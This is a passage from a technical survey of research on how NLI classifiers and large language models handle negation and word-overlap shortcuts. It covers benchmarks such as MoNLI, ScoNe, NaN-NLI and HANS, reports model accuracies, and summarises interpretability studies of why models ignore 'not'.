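| "... who was not very old, was not proud that he fell off a horse" | Neutral | 81.5% | 99.5% | 83.0% |
| "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" | Neutral | 91.0% | 8.9% | 70.4% |
| "... did not fall off a horse" | Entailment | 5.0% | 100.0% | 37.0% |
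| "... did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not too important" | Entailment | 5.0% | 100.0% | 29.0% |

With standard training, the model failed exactly where one negation applies to the noun. RoBERTa-large, trained on the same three datasets, scored 3% and 5% on those two types, so newer training data did not fix the problem that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT. The problem also affects the kind of classifier that current tools use, including the one described in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*.

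Training on MoNLI corrected the model's errors on single negation but introduced errors on double negation. The model now reversed the entailment even in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall", where the two negations cancel. It had got such pairs right before the training, probably by overlooking both negations. It still did well when "not" applied to something else, such as the cowboy's age, so it wasn't simply reacting to the word.

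NegNLI helped much less with single negations, although it contains thousands of sentences with "not". The model scored 100% on all six types, again with nouns it had not seen in training, only after She et al. added ScoNe's own training pairs to the MoNLI pairs.

A program that ignores negation gets four of ScoNe's six types right, or about 67% overall. An average score in the sixties may therefore mean that a model doesn't handle negation at all.

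### When "not" covers only part of a sentence

"Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" means that she felt betrayed. The "not" negates only "for the first time". NegNLI has few sentences like this, because its annotators always attached "not" to the main verb, where it normally negates the whole statement.

*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) introduces NaN-NLI, a test set for such cases. Its 48 premises come from a standard grammar of English by Rodney Huddleston and Geoffrey Pullum. Each has about five hypotheses, which change the premise as little as possible, for instance by moving the negative word or changing a number. The set has 258 pairs, of which 117 are contradictions, 97 are entailments and 44 are neutral.

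A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI had an F1 score of 0.862 on ordinary MNLI pairs with negation, 0.676 on the MNLI part of NegNLI and 0.580 on NaN-NLI. On NaN-NLI's neutral pairs, its F1 score was 0.207. It labelled every hypothesis correctly for 12 of the 48 premises. Most of its errors were false entailments, probably because the two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words. Further training on NegNLI raised its overall NaN-NLI score to 0.629 and the number of premises with every hypothesis labelled correctly to 14.

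Truong and colleagues broke down the errors of this retrained model by the kind of phrase in the premise:

| Kind of phrase | Example | Share of pairs mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" with a quantity | "not many", "not one" | 55.9% |
| "Not" with a negative adjective | "not unattractive" | 42.3% |
| Other negative words | "rarely", "in no time" | 33.3% |
| "Not" with a degree | "not very" | 30.0% |
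| "Not" with "even" or "only" | "not even Ed" | 26.1% |
| "Not" in a clause without a verb | "someone not afraid of taking risks" | 7.7% |
| "Not" with a prepositional phrase | "not for the first time" | 6.7% |
| "Not" with an alternative | "not on Friday but on Saturday" | 0.0% |

The model handled sentences like the one about the betrayed woman well. It had the most trouble with quantities. For the premise "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake", it correctly chose entailment for "More than two of them made the mistake." But it also chose entailment for "more than three", which the premise rules out. Its F1 score was 0.486 on the 133 pairs that combine negation with a quantity.

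With only 258 pairs, some rows of the table rest on very few examples, and sentences from a grammar book are more unusual than most real text. The percentages are a rough guide to which phrases are harder, but they don't predict how often a tool will go wrong on text such as news articles.

### Attempts to teach negation before NLI training

Adding labelled pairs of one kind to the training data improves accuracy on at least that kind. *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation* (2025) also reports that automatically generated negated pairs improved ELECTRA-small's accuracy on pairs with negation for all three labels. But the ScoNe results show how little such training can carry over to a slightly different pattern. Several researchers have therefore tried to improve the underlying network first, using ordinary text without NLI labels.

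When asked to complete "iOS is not developed by", BERT ranked "Apple" first, just as it did without the "not". To correct this, Hosseini and colleagues used rules to negate sentences from Wikipedia and placed each negated copy after its original. They then trained BERT to give the original word a low probability in the negated copy. After this training, BERT ranked "Microsoft" first for the iOS sentence and made fewer errors of this kind on four sets of negated statements.

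The benefit for NLI was smaller. Accuracy on the NegNLI pairs rose from 65.5% to 74.5% for RTE, from 44.2% to 46.0% for SNLI and from 60.6% to 60.9% for MNLI. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the long NLI training on SNLI or MNLI made the network lose what it had learned about negation. Mixing the two kinds of training did not help.

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) used two tasks, again with sentences from Wikipedia. In the first, the model predicts from one sentence whether the next will contain a negation. In the second, Next Sentence Prediction, it predicts whether one sentence comes right after another. The false continuations are the true ones with a negation added or removed. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the false one is "It displayed some images."

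Rezaei and Blanco made these changes with a set of rules, and 96 of the 100 they checked were correct. They had also tried GPT-4 and Llama 2, but both models kept rewording the sentences to preserve their meaning.

Predicting the continuation usually worked better than predicting a negation. The table shows accuracy on the NegNLI pairs with and without extra training on continuation prediction. The models went through the usual NLI training in both cases, after any extra training.

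| Model | RTE pairs | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52.7% → 74.5% | 44.8% → 47.4% | 63.5% → 65.0% |
| BERT-large | 53.4% → 78.9% | 50.0% → 52.7% | 67.5% → 67.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 58.7% → 78.7% | 55.2% → 54.6% | 67.1% → 66.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.7% → 87.2% | 56.0% → 56.5% | 69.9% → 69.9% |
| Always choosing the most common label | 78.9% | 56.5% | 39.3% |

The large gains are all on RTE, and they look less impressive beside the last row. BERT-large improved by more than 25 points but only matched a program that always answers "no entailment". On the SNLI pairs, none of the models beat the program that always answers "neutral". The RTE scores also vary a good deal between studies. Without extra training, BERT's accuracy was 52.7% for Rezaei and Blanco's base model and 65.5% for Hosseini and colleagues, a bigger difference than the nine points Hosseini and colleagues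 gained.

The method did more for question answering. Rezaei and Blanco tested it on CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about passages with negation. Crowd workers had also written versions of each passage that reworded it, changed the scope of the negation or removed the negation. RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 57.3%, and the share of questions it answered correctly for all versions of a passage rose from 2.4% to 17.6%. So the extra training can teach a model something useful about negation, but it does little to improve NLI labels once the model is trained on SNLI or MNLI.

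That work covered only three negative words, "not", "n't" and "never". In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) repeated the task of predicting a negation with 214 words and phrases, including "unable", "without" and "no longer". They then trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on SNLI and tested them on the negated pairs of MoNLI. Without the extra task, both models scored 6.0%. With it, the best versions reached 19.5% for BERT and 21.5% for RoBERTa, still far below guessing, and one version of RoBERTa fell to 4.5%.

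On ScoNe, Tan and Blanco's best versions of both models scored 64.6%, slightly less than a program that ignores negation would get. When they trained the models on the two benchmarks' own training pairs instead, accuracy exceeded 99% on several test sets. For now, anyone who needs an NLI classifier to handle a particular kind of negation will do better by adding a few hundred or a few thousand training examples of that kind than by choosing a network with better general training.

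Some newer general models need no such examples for simple sentences. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B three statements and a claim that matched one of them, with or without "not". It judged 98.9% of the claims correctly. However, four of the seven models they tried scored below 60% when no statement matched the claim.

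## Negation in large language models

Using an LLM judge instead of a classifier trained on SNLI or MNLI fixes part of the problem. Large instruction-tuned LLMs usually detect when a "not" makes a true hypothesis false. But commercial models released in 2026 still make mistakes when the question contains a negation, and few studies have tested any large model on harder pairs, such as those in MoNLI, where "not" reverses the direction of entailment.

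### GPT-3 and its successors

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested LLMs on the pairs of NegNLI and NaN-NLI and on 200 pairs from MoNLI. The prompt gave the premise, turned the hypothesis into a question and asked "True, False, or Neither?" The models included GPT-J (6 billion parameters), GPT-3 (175 billion) and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy with no solved examples in the prompt. For the last column, Truong and colleagues added a sentence saying that the question requires reasoning about negation.

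| Pairs | Random guessing | GPT-J | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, told about negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegNLI, from SNLI | 33% | 31.6% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| NegNLI, from MNLI | 33% | 27.5% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| NegNLI, from RTE | 50% | 21.1% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| NaN-NLI | 33% | 29.8% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| MoNLI | 50% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-3 is almost thirty times the size of GPT-J but did little better than guessing on most of the pairs. InstructGPT did much better. On the SNLI pairs, it beat the RoBERTa classifier that Hossain and colleagues had trained on SNLI, which scored 51.9%. InstructGPT's 80.7% on the RTE pairs is less impressive, because always answering "no entailment" scores 78.9%.

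Truong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than size. They cite FLAN-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned model with only 11 billion parameters, and say it outperforms GPT-3 on most of the entailment sets. In their figures, it does so only on the SNLI and RTE pairs, and GPT-3 was ahead on NaN-NLI by 46.9% to 37.6%. The comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT is stronger evidence, although OpenAI had not published its tuning data, which may have included similar tasks.

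On MoNLI, instruction tuning didn't help, and the reminder about negation made results worse. Truong and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT wrongly inferred from "every dog is an animal" that a man who doesn't own a dog doesn't own an animal. In February 2023, ChatGPT also gave them a wrong answer to a question of this kind. The same mistake explains BERT's score of 2.2% on MoNLI's negated pairs.

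By contrast, larger models did worse than smaller ones when Truong and colleagues asked them to complete statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of". They more often gave wrong words such as "painkiller". On an error score where 0 is best, GPT-J got 0.083, GPT-3 0.172 and InstructGPT 0.195. So instruction tuning improved the entailment labels but not the completions.

Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT had done well in a small trial on difficult examples.

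### Opposite hypotheses for the same premise

Two years later, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) found in *Negation* that model size does help. They took pairs from SNLI and from FEVER, a dataset of factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and dropped the neutral ones. They then used a program to add a negation to the main verb of each hypothesis, or to remove one, and corrected the results by hand. For example, "There is someone jumping" became "There isn't anyone jumping." The premise entails one of the two hypotheses and contradicts the other. In this two-label entailment task, the LLM had to answer "True" or "False" to each hypothesis.

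A model that overlooks "not" would answer both hypotheses the same way. Vrabcová and colleagues therefore measured how often a model gave opposite answers, which random guessing would do half the time. These are the English results, from 2,600 FEVER premises and 6,261 SNLI premises:

| Model | Parameters | FEVER | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 73.5% | 81.2% |
| | 8 billion | 88.6% | 86.9% |
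| | 70 billion | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| | 7 billion | 89.5% | 77.4% |
| | 72 billion | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| Mistral | 12 billion | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| | 22 billion | 91.5% | 66.8% |
| | 123 billion | 91.3% | 80.6% |

Most of the improvement comes between the smallest and the middle-sized models. On SNLI the pattern is less regular, and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model did much worse than the smaller Mistral model. Vrabcová and colleagues think FEVER is easier because its long premises state the relevant facts, while SNLI's short photo captions leave more to common sense.

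These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models handle negation, because a model can give opposite answers to a sentence and its negation and get both wrong. Even the best model gave the same answer to both for 5% of the FEVER premises and 8% of the SNLI premises. A tool that checks thousands of claims would run into many such cases.

The test also leaves out the hardest kinds of negation. It has no neutral pairs, and a model can pass by judging the hypothesis without "not" and then swapping the answer. That method would not help with a premise like "She has no dog" and the hypothesis "She has no animal", where the right label is neutral.

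Vrabcová and colleagues also translated the pairs into Czech, German and Ukrainian with DeepL. The models did worst in Czech, where word order is freer than in English. Some of the gap between languages may come from the translation. In one Ukrainian sentence, DeepL translated "pb and j" as ice cream with soy beans.

The Qwen models did unusually well on English SNLI hypotheses without negation, but not on the translated or negated versions. Vrabcová and colleagues wonder whether Qwen's training data included SNLI's test pairs. If so, a high score on SNLI is weak evidence of how well an LLM judge will label new text.

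### Negation in the question itself

The writer of an LLM judge's prompt can also introduce a negation. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 yes/no questions about words such as "might", "probably" and "must". In one prompt, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" This is a form of entailment, since the model has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the premise.

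Hasan and colleagues asked the same things without negation, with a negative prefix ("Is it incorrect that ...?", "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?") and with "not" ("Is it not correct that ...?", "Is it not valid to conclude that ...?"). The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

| Model | No negation, conclusion follows | No negation, conclusion doesn't follow | Negative prefix | "Not" |
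|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 63.2% | 29.8% |

The question behind the large drop in the last column, "Is it not correct that ...?", is ambiguous. People often use it to invite agreement, in which case "yes" means the statement is correct. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 84.5% of these questions and to 23.5% of those with a prefix, so it probably read many of the former as invitations to agree. Hasan and colleagues also raise this possibility. The models may have understood the negation in an ordinary way that the scoring counts as wrong.

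Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and on questions where "no" is correct, and called the lower of the two its "competence floor". Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 50%, the level of random guessing. Most of the others lean towards "yes" or towards "no" whatever the question, and a few small ones, such as Qwen3 0.6B, give the same answer almost every time. This bias also appeared in questions without negation, so it isn't mainly a negation problem.

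The floor is low for the stronger models partly because of how the benchmark defines a correct answer. Suppose Savir might be at the party. The benchmark counts "yes" as the correct answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", because "might" doesn't imply "probably". But "might" doesn't rule out "probably" either, so "no" is a reasonable answer. In NLI terms the pair is neutral, a label that a yes/no question doesn't allow. Opus 4.7 got only 24.8% of the negated questions right when the conclusion didn't follow, which lowered its floor to 57%.

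Hasan and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever the model allowed it and, for the open models, took the first word of the reply as the answer, so the scores reflect quick answers. They are still a good reason to write an LLM judge's prompt without negation and to offer "neutral" as an option.

### Repeating the answer to the question without "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested question answering instead of entailment. They took questions from six benchmarks on general facts, logical reasoning and images, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid is a good answer.

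They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version.

| Model | Same answer despite the negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

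The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than the largest open one. Llama and OLMo answered only the text questions, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the models tested, judged whether two answers were the same. In a check on Gemma 3 12B's answers, GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts agreed with the majority of three human judges 98% of the time.

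When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. The models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If a model's confidence came from knowing the fact, higher confidence should have made that answer easier to avoid.

These questions are odd. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a reader might well take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical or ambiguous questions but kept merely unnatural ones. The 37% to 71% therefore isn't an error rate for entailment labels. An LLM judge only has to compare two sentences it is given, whereas these questions require the model to pick a new answer from memory.

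### Late layers that override the negation

Two studies from 2026 looked inside open models to find out why they ignore "not". An LLM processes its prompt in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and groups of neurons then transform the information at each position. The model predicts the next word from the information accumulated at the final position.

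*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 648 pairs of sentence-completion prompts. For a prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the test is whether the model gives a higher score to a right answer such as "mammal" than to a wrong one such as "frog". Six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, scored the right answer higher for 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation but for only 45% to 58% of those with it.

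The models did react to the "not". In more than 95% of cases, adding it moved the scores towards the right answer, but often not far enough to change which one came first. Zhou and colleagues traced the steps mainly in Llama 3.1 8B:

1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of the word it denies, such as "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell almost perfectly from that position whether the phrase is negated.
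2. Around layer 14, attention carries a representation of the whole phrase to the final position. When the phrase is "not gas", for example, this representation favours the word "solid".
3. Neurons in later layers strengthen words that fit, such as "metal".
4. Around layer 17, other attention heads work against this by favouring words that often occur near the denied word, such as "frog" near "amphibian".

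To test the last step, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in the later layers. From a chosen layer onwards, they limited attention at the final position to that position itself and the first token of the prompt, which carries no meaning. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose in all six models, for example from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. Accuracy on the prompts without negation hardly changed.

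This is good evidence that late attention causes some of the errors. But the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, and their scores are probably a little too high, because the best layer was chosen using the same prompts. During OLMo 2's training, its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on and then partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcut forms early, when the model is learning which words go together.

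### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

Yoon and colleagues did their main analysis on Gemma 3 12B. For a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", attention moves the effect of "not" to the words that name the kind of answer, "the capital of". In the middle layers, this effect passes from those words to the final position, where it shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question is about. When they subtracted the average shift, the model went back to the answer it gives without "not" in up to 48.6% of cases.

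The shift has three effects in the later layers. Attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" by attending to "Spain" do so less. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Some neurons promote particular cities, such as Paris.

These neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. That works for the question about Spain, but for a question about France, a model that favors Paris could easily give the one answer it should avoid. In 42 of 44 model-benchmark combinations, the models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their usual replacement.

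The same mechanism operates more weakly when the model fails. On questions where the model changed its answer under negation, the share of one attention head's attention that went to words pointing to the original answer fell from 36.3% without negation to 8.6% with it. On questions where the model repeated its original answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. agree that large language models process "not", but often too weakly to overcome a strong association. They disagree about what replaces the original answer. Zhou et al. found words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80% of their examples, and signs of suppression in just over 30%. They conclude that the models mostly build a meaning for the negated phrase. Yoon et al. found suppression combined with a stock replacement. The prompts may explain part of the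 difference. "Not gas" leaves only a few alternatives, which a model can learn as a group, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities.

Yoon and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method that strengthens the shift negation already causes in the model, more so when the model is confident of its original answer. After training on one benchmark, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 96.6% of that benchmark's cases, up from 58.1%, and in 85.0% of cases on the other five, up from 46.9%. Its scores on general tests hardly changed.

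Ordinary fine-tuning raised these rates about as much, but the model learned to give the same few replacements almost every time. Retrained NLI classifiers similarly learned a pattern that fits the new examples instead of the meaning of "not".

Tan and Blanco also gave Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters the extra training they had used on BERT and RoBERTa. This improved results on all five of their benchmarks, two of which test entailment. Training on words such as "unable" and "careless" generally helped more than training on "not".

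### Matching events before comparing them

Neither of these accounts explains how an LLM labels a pair of sentences. Doan and colleagues studied that directly, in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They propose that the model first looks for a statement about the same event as the claim, and only then checks whether exactly one of the two is negated. They write this as

$$r = \sum_i m_i \, p_i \, p_c$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ describes the same event as the claim and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is 1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated, and $p_c$ is defined the same way for the claim. The model should answer "true" if $r$ is 1, "false" if it is −1 and "unknown" if it is 0.

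If the statement is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA", the events match, so $r = 1 \times (-1) \times 1 = -1$ and the claim is false. If the claim is "John visited PlaceB", the events differ, so $r$ is 0 and the "not" makes no difference.

Both models behaved much like this. When Doan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B three statements, adding or removing "not" in the relevant one shifted its preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant one. For Phi-4 Mini the ratio was 15. They also took the part of each model's internal state that seemed to record whether the claim was negated and swapped in the same part from another prompt. Even in the control test with the lowest score, Qwen3-8B's answer still changed as the formula predicts in 88% of cases, and Phi-4 Mini's in 77%.

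A model that works this way would avoid the "not means contradiction" shortcut on simple pairs, because two negated sentences about the same event agree. But the formula covers only events with the same subject, verb and object. For the premise "The children are not holding plants" and the hypothesis "The children are not holding flowers", the objects differ, so the formula gives "unknown", although the premise entails the hypothesis. Doan and colleagues deliberately left such cases out, so their results don't show whether these models can handle MoNLI.

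### The strongest models of late 2026

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The most recent commercial models they tested were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on question answering, and Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on yes/no questions about probability. The studies of models' internal workings mostly used open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

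The strongest models do not necessarily share these weaknesses. Larger models did better in the entailment tests by Vrabcová and colleagues, and Gemma 3 repeated its original answer much less often at 27 billion parameters than at 4 billion. A model that reasons before it answers can also work through a double negation step by step, though Hasan and colleagues mostly prevented such reasoning. But Claude Sonnet 5 still repeated about 40% of its answers, so a newer or more capable model may still have the problem.

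Anyone planning to use one of these models as a judge can test it on a few hundred pairs from MoNLI and ScoNe, with the exact prompt the tool will use. Those pairs include the reversed entailments and double negations that a test with only "True" and "False" leaves out. Some newly written pairs are worth adding, because both sets have been public for years and the model may have seen them in training.

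## The HANS test of word overlap and sentence structure

Word overlap is another cue that lets a model pick a label without interpreting the sentence, and Naik and colleagues found it behind many of one network's errors. Given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", a model can reach the right label, entailment, by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", the check still gives entailment, which is now wrong.

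McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set that tells the two methods apart. They named it HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, and it targets three shortcuts:

| Rule | What a model using it assumes | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made only of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
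| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

The rules are nested. Every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run uses only words from the premise. The reverse doesn't hold. In "The doctor near the actor danced", "the actor danced" is an unbroken run of words but not a constituent, because "the actor" belongs with "near".

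### Why the rules pay off in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted how often each rule gives the right label in MNLI's training data. The rules are nested, so the counts in the first row include those in the other two.

| Rule | Pairs that support it | Pairs that go against it | Share it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

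The overlap rule applies to only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%. A model that always followed it would get 261 pairs wrong, or 0.07% of the data, so training would have few errors to correct.

Even those 261 pairs are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model can keep the overlap rule and still label these correctly by treating a negation found only in the premise as a sign of contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

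The crowd workers probably caused this imbalance too. Deleting words from the premise is an easy way to write a true sentence, but a worker who wants a false or uncertain one has little reason to reuse exactly the same words. McCoy and colleagues expect the same problem in any dataset that crowd workers write this way.

### How McCoy and colleagues built the pairs

HANS contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. For each rule, five templates produce pairs that the rule labels correctly and five produce pairs that it labels incorrectly. One template pairs "The lawyer by the actor ran" with "The actor ran", and varies the nouns, prepositions and verbs. The pairs for the three rules don't overlap, so a pair that tests the subsequence rule never has a constituent as its hypothesis.

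McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary for HANS's templates so that sentences stay plausible when their nouns are swapped. Otherwise, a model could correctly judge that "The student read the book" does not entail "The book read the student" just because books don't read. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction the test requires, because a model might otherwise be tested on grammar missing from its training data. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only learn this from data in which a whole clause follows "believed".

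HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are often hard to separate in these pairs. For example, "The judge helped the actor" doesn't rule out "The actor helped the judge", so the pair is strictly neutral, but a reader would usually take the premise to suggest that the help went one way. McCoy and colleagues count both "neutral" and "contradiction" predictions as non-entailment. They also tried training the models on two labels from the start, which changed little.

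HANS has equal numbers of both labels, so random guessing scores 50%. A model that always follows the rules also scores 50%, because it gets every entailment right and every non-entailment wrong. An overall score near 50% can therefore come from guessing or from a very strong bias, and only the separate scores for each label distinguish the two.

### Near-perfect on one half, near zero on the other

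McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The decomposable attention model matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. ESIM reads the words in order. SPINN also receives a tree of each sentence's grammatical structure. The fourth model is BERT-base.

| Model | MNLI | Rule is right: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Rule is wrong: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
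|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models chose entailment almost every time. Where the rule gives the wrong answer, most of their scores are below 10%, far worse than guessing. The decomposable attention model couldn't have done better on swapped sentences because it has no access to word order, but ESIM, which does, didn't use it.

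BERT's average of 12% on the pairs that break the rules conceals large differences between constructions:

| Premise | Hypothesis | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|
| *Overlap* | | |
| "The senators mentioned the artist" | "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" | "The senators helped the managers" | 0% |
| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" | "The banker called the tourists" | 18% |
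| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | "The doctors saw the manager" | 25% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" | "The presidents saw the tourists" | 39% |
| *Subsequence* | | |
| "The senators paid in the office danced" | "The senators paid in the office" | 0% |
| "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" | "The senator saw the actor" | 1% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" | "The managers heard the secretary" | 2% |
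| "The managers near the scientist shouted" | "The scientist shouted" | 6% |
| "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" | "The actors presented the doctors" | 10% |
| *Constituent* | | |
| "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" | "The lawyer danced" | 0% |
| "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" | "The athletes saw the author" | 1% |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" | "The artists saw the authors" | 8% |
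| "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" | "The lawyer saw the banker" | 22% |
| "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" | "The doctor resigned" | 49% |

BERT labeled the clause after "if" as not entailed about half the time but never did so for the main clause of the same sentence, so it wasn't mechanically applying one rule.

A few of these labels are stricter than the usual NLI standard. Somebody who reads "Probably the artists saw the authors" might reasonably choose entailment, as might a reader who trusts what the tourists said about the lawyer. But "The senators mentioned the artist" doesn't entail "The artist mentioned the senators" on any reasonable reading, and BERT scored zero on examples of that kind.

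### Human readers on the same pairs

HANS is hard for crowd workers too. McCoy and colleagues collected judgments from 95 of them, after excluding 105 others who got at least one of ten very easy control questions wrong. The 95 workers were right 76% of the time, while three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%. In a separate study, Nangia and Bowman measured 92% accuracy for crowd workers on MNLI.

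Some of the sentences are known to mislead readers. In an older experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin.

But the workers' mistakes were spread evenly. They got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right, whereas BERT got about 97% and 12%. So the workers' mistakes didn't come from a habit of answering "entailment" whenever the words matched.

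### Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs to the MNLI training data, built from the same 30 templates as HANS but not found in HANS itself. After training on the larger set, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and ESIM scored 99% or more. The decomposable attention model still got only 26% of the overlap non-entailments right, as expected of a model that does not use word order. BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, while SPINN's fell by 3 points and the decomposable attention model's by 6.

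A score of 100% could mean that the models had memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues retrained them five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those. BERT sometimes transferred what it had learned to templates it hadn't trained on. For example, it got all the swapped pairs right, such as the one about the senators and the artist.

When the training data included passive premises that entail their hypothesis ("The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors") but none that don't, BERT got 0% of the missing kind right. It also scored 0% on the missing kind when the training data included only passive premises that don't entail their hypothesis. It had apparently learned that a passive premise always goes with whichever label it had seen. The problem was milder with "because" and "unless" clauses. BERT correctly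 rejected "The senators ran" after "Unless the senators ran", but when the "because" template was missing from training, it accepted "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran" only 3% of the time.

The retrained BERT also did better on a separate dataset of comparisons, with pairs like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" and the same sentence with the animals swapped. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues think the gain was smaller for long sentences because HANS sentences are mostly short.

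### Is the training data at fault, or the model?

BERT may have failed either because it never learned enough grammar from its general training on text, or because it did but training on MNLI didn't teach it to use that grammar. McCoy and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because an earlier study found BERT good at matching verbs with their subjects, which is hard to do without telling subjects from objects. But they note that SPINN did better than ESIM on some parts of HANS with the same training data, so the design of the model matters as well.

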